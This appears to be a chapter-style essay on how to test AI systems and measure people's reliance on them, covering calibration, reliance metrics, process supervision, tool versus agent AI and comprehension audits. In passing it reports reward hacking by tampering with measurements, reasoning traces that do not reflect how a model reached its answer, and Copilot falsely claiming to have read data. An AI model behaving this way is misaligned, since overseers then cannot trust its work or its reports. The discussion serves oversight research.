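If few people open the sources behind an AI's answer, a lot depends on how the AI was tested beforehand. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions for trusting AI agents, meaning systems that can carry out many steps with little human input. An agent should have shown that it is competent in the subject. Its claims should be *falsifiable*, which here means that it supplies enough of its evidence and reasoning for others to prove it wrong. And it should behave honestly, for instance by admitting the limits of its knowledge and revising its answer when the evidence changes.

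Someone who plans to accept a verdict depends mostly on the AI's competence, while someone who uses the AI as an instrument depends more on falsifiability, because they intend to judge for themselves. Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research propose these conditions as goals and don't test whether any current system meets them.

### Testing a system whose verdicts people will accept

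Overall accuracy can mislead a user whose question isn't typical of the test questions. Suppose a chatbot correctly judges 95% of captions on photos of famous landmarks, but only 60% on photos of ordinary streets. On a test with 900 landmarks and 100 streets, it scores 91.5%. The neighbour's flood photo shows an ordinary street, so the relevant figure is 60%. Testers should report accuracy separately for each type of question. They also have to repeat the test as the world changes. Marchal and colleagues suggest checking whether updating a system to reflect a new pope also updates related facts, such as the Catholic Church's views on certain issues.

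Testers should also measure calibration in the statistical sense, not in Magnus's sense of asking about things one already knows. A system is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. Confidence-based routing requires good calibration, but the system's confidence must also vary between answers. A system that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence scores to decide which answers to send to people.

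Averages also hide rare but very harmful errors. To be 95% confident that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice less than once in 1,000 answers, testers need to check about 3,000 answers and find no dangerous ones. Even that won't reveal errors that somebody provokes on purpose, as when a printed patch made image classifiers label images as toasters. Marchal and colleagues recommend adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail. They also want the public to help decide how much error is acceptable before a system may work autonomously in fields such as medicine or law.

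A verdict shouldn't depend on what the user seems to expect. Testers can ask each question neutrally and then again with a false suggestion, as WITNESS did with the photo of the missile strike in Kyiv, and report the share of correct answers that become wrong. The suggestion should contain almost no evidence, because the system ought to change its answer if the user supplies evidence such as an older copy of the photo.

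### Testing a system that people will use to investigate

A system can do badly on all of these tests and still be a good tool for investigation, so other measures suit that use better. Many of the chatbots that failed to identify news photos, for example, could read the blurred signs in them.

| What to measure | How to test it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant sources found | Ask questions for which experts have already collected the sources | Sources the experts missed too |
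| Exactness of quotations | Have software compare each quotation with the page | Exact quotations that mislead out of context |
| Inclusion of contrary evidence | Ask questions with known sources on both sides, and count how often the AI returns both | Whether it returns the best evidence for each side |
| Record of what the AI searched and discarded | Repeat some of the recorded searches and compare the results | Searches missing from the record |
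| Users' accuracy when the AI is wrong | Give people questions with known answers, including some the AI gets wrong | How people behave outside an experiment |

The record should come from the software that runs the searches, not from the language model's description of them. Copilot, for example, claimed to have read camera data from a file that had none. Marchal and colleagues propose standard logs that nobody can alter afterwards. They also want users to be able to ask how much weight an agent gave to conflicting evidence, and under what conditions its conclusion would no longer hold. Users could then check those conditions. If an AI's answer includes "this is wrong if the pharmacy closed before this year", they can look up whether it did. But Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that users may ignore a long explanation, or trust the system more just because it gives one.

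### Measuring whether people follow the right advice

To find out whether an AI changes people's answers for better or worse, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them answer again. They leave out cases in which the first answer matched the advice, and calculate two figures from the rest:

- *Relative AI reliance*: when the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, how often did the person switch to the right answer?
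- *Relative self-reliance*: when the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, how often did the person keep the right answer?

Suppose a user judges 100 captioned photos in this way, with the following results:

| First answer | Chatbot's verdict | Photos | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Right for all 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Right for 12, wrong for 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Right for 7, wrong for 3 |
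| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Wrong for all 10 |

Relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 70%. The user's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, but the chatbot alone is right 80% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either alone, so this user's reliance narrowly fails to qualify. Someone who always followed the chatbot would score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and would get one more photo right than this user.

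Simpler measures are less informative. The user's final answer matches the chatbot's for 85 of the 100 photos. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this figure the *agreement fraction*, but it doesn't show whether the user was right to agree. Asking people how much they rely on an AI isn't a good substitute either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants' answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice.

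Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Half also saw which words had most influenced the AI. Seeing these words raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance went from 72% to 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI normally classified 86% of such reviews correctly, but the researchers chose 16 reviews, half of which it had misclassified. If people behaved the same way with the AI at its normal accuracy, and their mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes, they would be right about 67% of the time. People can therefore score reasonably well on both measures and still lose most of the benefit of an accurate AI.

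Explanations can also move the two measures in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations increased appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points overall, but that people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%).

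Researchers haven't settled on one set of measures. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used Schemmer's approach, ten looked only at whether people ended up following right and wrong advice, and two used a third scheme. Twenty had people answer before they saw the advice. The calculation requires this, but committing to an answer first is also one of the forcing functions that reduced over-reliance in the experiment with photos of meals, so people who ask a chatbot without first answering themselves may over-rely on it more than these studies suggest.

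Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out a contradiction in the usual way of counting. The user in the example above does better than they would alone but worse than the chatbot, which suggests they should have followed it more often. Yet 13 of their 21 final mistakes match a wrong verdict from the chatbot, and the broader definition counts all 13 as over-reliance.

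Guo and colleagues avoid this by separating how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. The user and the chatbot disagreed about 30 photos, and the user followed the chatbot on 15 of them. If the screen showed enough information for a perfectly rational user to tell who was right each time, that user would have followed the chatbot on 20 photos and scored 90. A user who followed it on only 15, all of them photos where it was right, would have scored 85. Of the 11 points the real user lost, 5 came from following the chatbot too rarely and 6 from following it on the wrong photos. Telling people how accurate the AI is might help with the first problem, while better evidence or more time to think might help with the second. If nothing on the screen could have helped the user tell when the chatbot was right, the best policy was to follow it every time.

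### Judging the steps instead of the result

People who train an AI can reward it for good final results or supervise the steps it takes to get there. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 post by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, which was then building the research assistant Elicit, argues for supervising the steps. In one example, a process-based system helps someone decide whether to take iron supplements. It would first clarify the question and search for papers. It would then check whether each paper studied similar people, was a randomised trial and had an acceptable risk of bias, and summarise the papers that passed. People can demonstrate or correct each of these steps without waiting to see whether the supplements work.

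This helps with questions that have no result to learn from, such as the effects of a policy over several decades. Stuhlmüller and Byun also claim a safety benefit. Rewarding results invites reward hacking, and a capable enough system may find it easier to tamper with the measurements than to do the work. It has fewer opportunities to do so if people understand what each of its parts does and why that part should do it well. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its plan and parts, though they had no record of identical telescopes to rely on.

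The Ought post concedes that training a whole system on its results almost always does better on whatever measure the developers choose. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole outperformed systems with separate, understandable parts. Developers who have such parts will also be tempted to adjust them together to raise the final score, after which a part labelled "assess risk of bias" may do something else. One reader of the post added that people might better spend their limited supervision time describing the desired result more precisely. Sound steps also aren't enough if an important one is missing, as when GPT-5-mini split a case of deception into ten questions about gardening.

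Since then, language models have begun to write out their reasoning before answering, which seems to give people steps to judge. But according to Marchal and colleagues, this reasoning may be a plausible explanation for an answer the model had already reached. Someone who approves every written step may then be approving a process that didn't produce the answer. For tasks whose results nobody can check automatically, developers have also found a compromise in which a second model scores the output against a list of criteria.

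Marchal and colleagues expect that if AI systems outperform people in some subjects, evaluators will have to judge whether the systems' reasoning is plausible, consistent and testable instead of whether it is accurate. Testability seems the safest of these criteria, because plausible explanations often misled people in experiments. Users can also check some steps without knowing how the model actually reasoned. For example, if software copied a quotation from a page, the quotation is on that page.

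### Tools, oracles and agents

In 2012, people were already debating whether an AI that only informs is safer than one that acts. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the group had neglected the difference between tools and agents. Google Maps plans routes much better than a person can, but it only displays them, and the driver decides whether to follow them. A *tool AI* would do the same for other kinds of plan, while an agent would carry the plans out. An *oracle AI*, a closely related idea, would only answer questions.

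Critics replied that a display can be dangerous too, depending on how the system selects what to display. One commenter under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* worried about self-fulfilling predictions. A forecast that a bank will fail could cause customers to withdraw their money, so an oracle optimized only for accuracy might select that forecast. Another commenter answered that an oracle optimized only for the current question has no incentive to influence later ones. That seems right, but it doesn't solve the bank problem, because there the answer affects the event being predicted.

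The other worry was that users would add little protection if they carried out a tool's plans without understanding them. Most of the benefit of a very capable tool would come from plans too complicated for people to work out themselves. A driver who follows Google Maps' suggested route without looking at the map accepts a verdict in the same way, on a small scale.

Users may also let the tool act. A system administrator in the same discussion said that programs routinely start by answering a question and, once they do so reliably, get permission to act with as little human input as possible. The administrator had learned from many errors how to do this safely and still got surprises. AI companies have since followed the same progression. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning it completed most of a task while a person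 supervised and approved the output.

Karnofsky may still be right about safety. A person who has to approve a plan can refuse it, which helps if they can judge the plan. But a developer can't guarantee that a tool will stay a tool, because that depends on what users and other developers do with it.

### Auditing what researchers understand

At the leading AI companies, agents now produce more than people can read. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They know of no documented case in which a leading company uses debate or another scalable oversight procedure in production. Their proposal, published in October, is to test the people responsible for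 the work:

1. Independent auditors with long-term access to the company choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They choose some pieces at random and others because of warning signs.
2. They study it, then call in the people responsible at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
3. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, those people explain the design, the results and the ways the work can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer.
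4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the gap. Repeated failures can cost a unit its permission to release anything.

At least one person must thoroughly understand each important aspect of the design, the software and the process. The team must know the findings well, but doesn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does internally, since nobody in the field fully understands that.

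If a quarter of the pieces of work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they miss one case in five, the first example requires 21 audits instead of 17. Like random checks of citations, the audits will probably miss a single badly understood component, so the auditors also look for warning signs.

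A study by Bodkin and colleagues of more than 2,000 public software projects from AI developers and other large organisations provides evidence that human attention is thinning. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. These figures suggest that reviewers write roughly as many comments as before, but spread over almost three times as much code. The comment rate might also have fallen because the code was cleaner, and public projects may differ from these organisations' private work.

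No company has tried the audits yet, so nobody knows whether auditors would agree on grades or whether teams that pass make fewer dangerous mistakes. An engineer can explain a design well and still overlook a bug. Auditors may also hesitate to fail a company that pays them or controls their access, which is why Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits by auditors the company doesn't choose.

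A more basic objection is that AI reviewers might catch more errors than people who understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown AI review to be good enough to replace human understanding. Lean is a partial exception, but it checks proofs against exact statements, and most AI research has nothing comparable.

### Matching the design to the task

Three questions help in choosing a design. Can the user check the answer with little effort compared with the loss the check would prevent? Does the system have a scored track record on this kind of question? Who bears the loss if the answer is wrong?

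If a verdict is easy to check, the AI's track record matters less. If the verdict is too hard to check but the AI has a good track record, accepting it may be the best option, as with a hurricane forecast. If the verdict is too hard to check and the AI lacks a good track record, no interface will make the verdict reliable, and the AI is more useful for finding sources or suggesting considerations. When a decision could harm other people, the person making it should count their losses as well, may owe them reasons, and should keep a record that lets them challenge the decision.

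| Task | Cheap check? | Scored record? | Who bears the cost of error? | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling a trivial question at dinner | Usually | Rarely for the exact topic | The user | Accept the answer, or open one source |
| Checking a flood photo before sharing it | Often, with a map and an image search | Only small tests, with poor results | Everyone who believes the caption | Ask for leads and check them |
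| Fact-checking thousands of sentences | Not for all of them | Yes, if experts label a sample | Readers | Route by confidence and show people evidence only |
| Forecasting a hurricane's track | Not before the storm | Yes | Residents | Use the best-tested forecast, with officials deciding on evacuation |
| Screening papers for a medical review | For papers the AI keeps, but not for those it drops | For some tools | Patients | Measure sensitivity, add a human screener and save the search record |
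| Proving a theorem in Lean | Yes, by program | Not needed | People who build on the result | Let Lean check the proof and have an expert read the statement |
| Sentencing a defendant | No | Not for what sentence is just | The defendant and the public | Use AI to find documents, with the judge deciding and giving reasons |
| Automating AI research | Only for parts of it | Partial | The company and the public | Combine automated tests, sampled human review and comprehension audits |
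| Deciding whether to leave a job | No | No | The user and their family | Ask for considerations, then decide |
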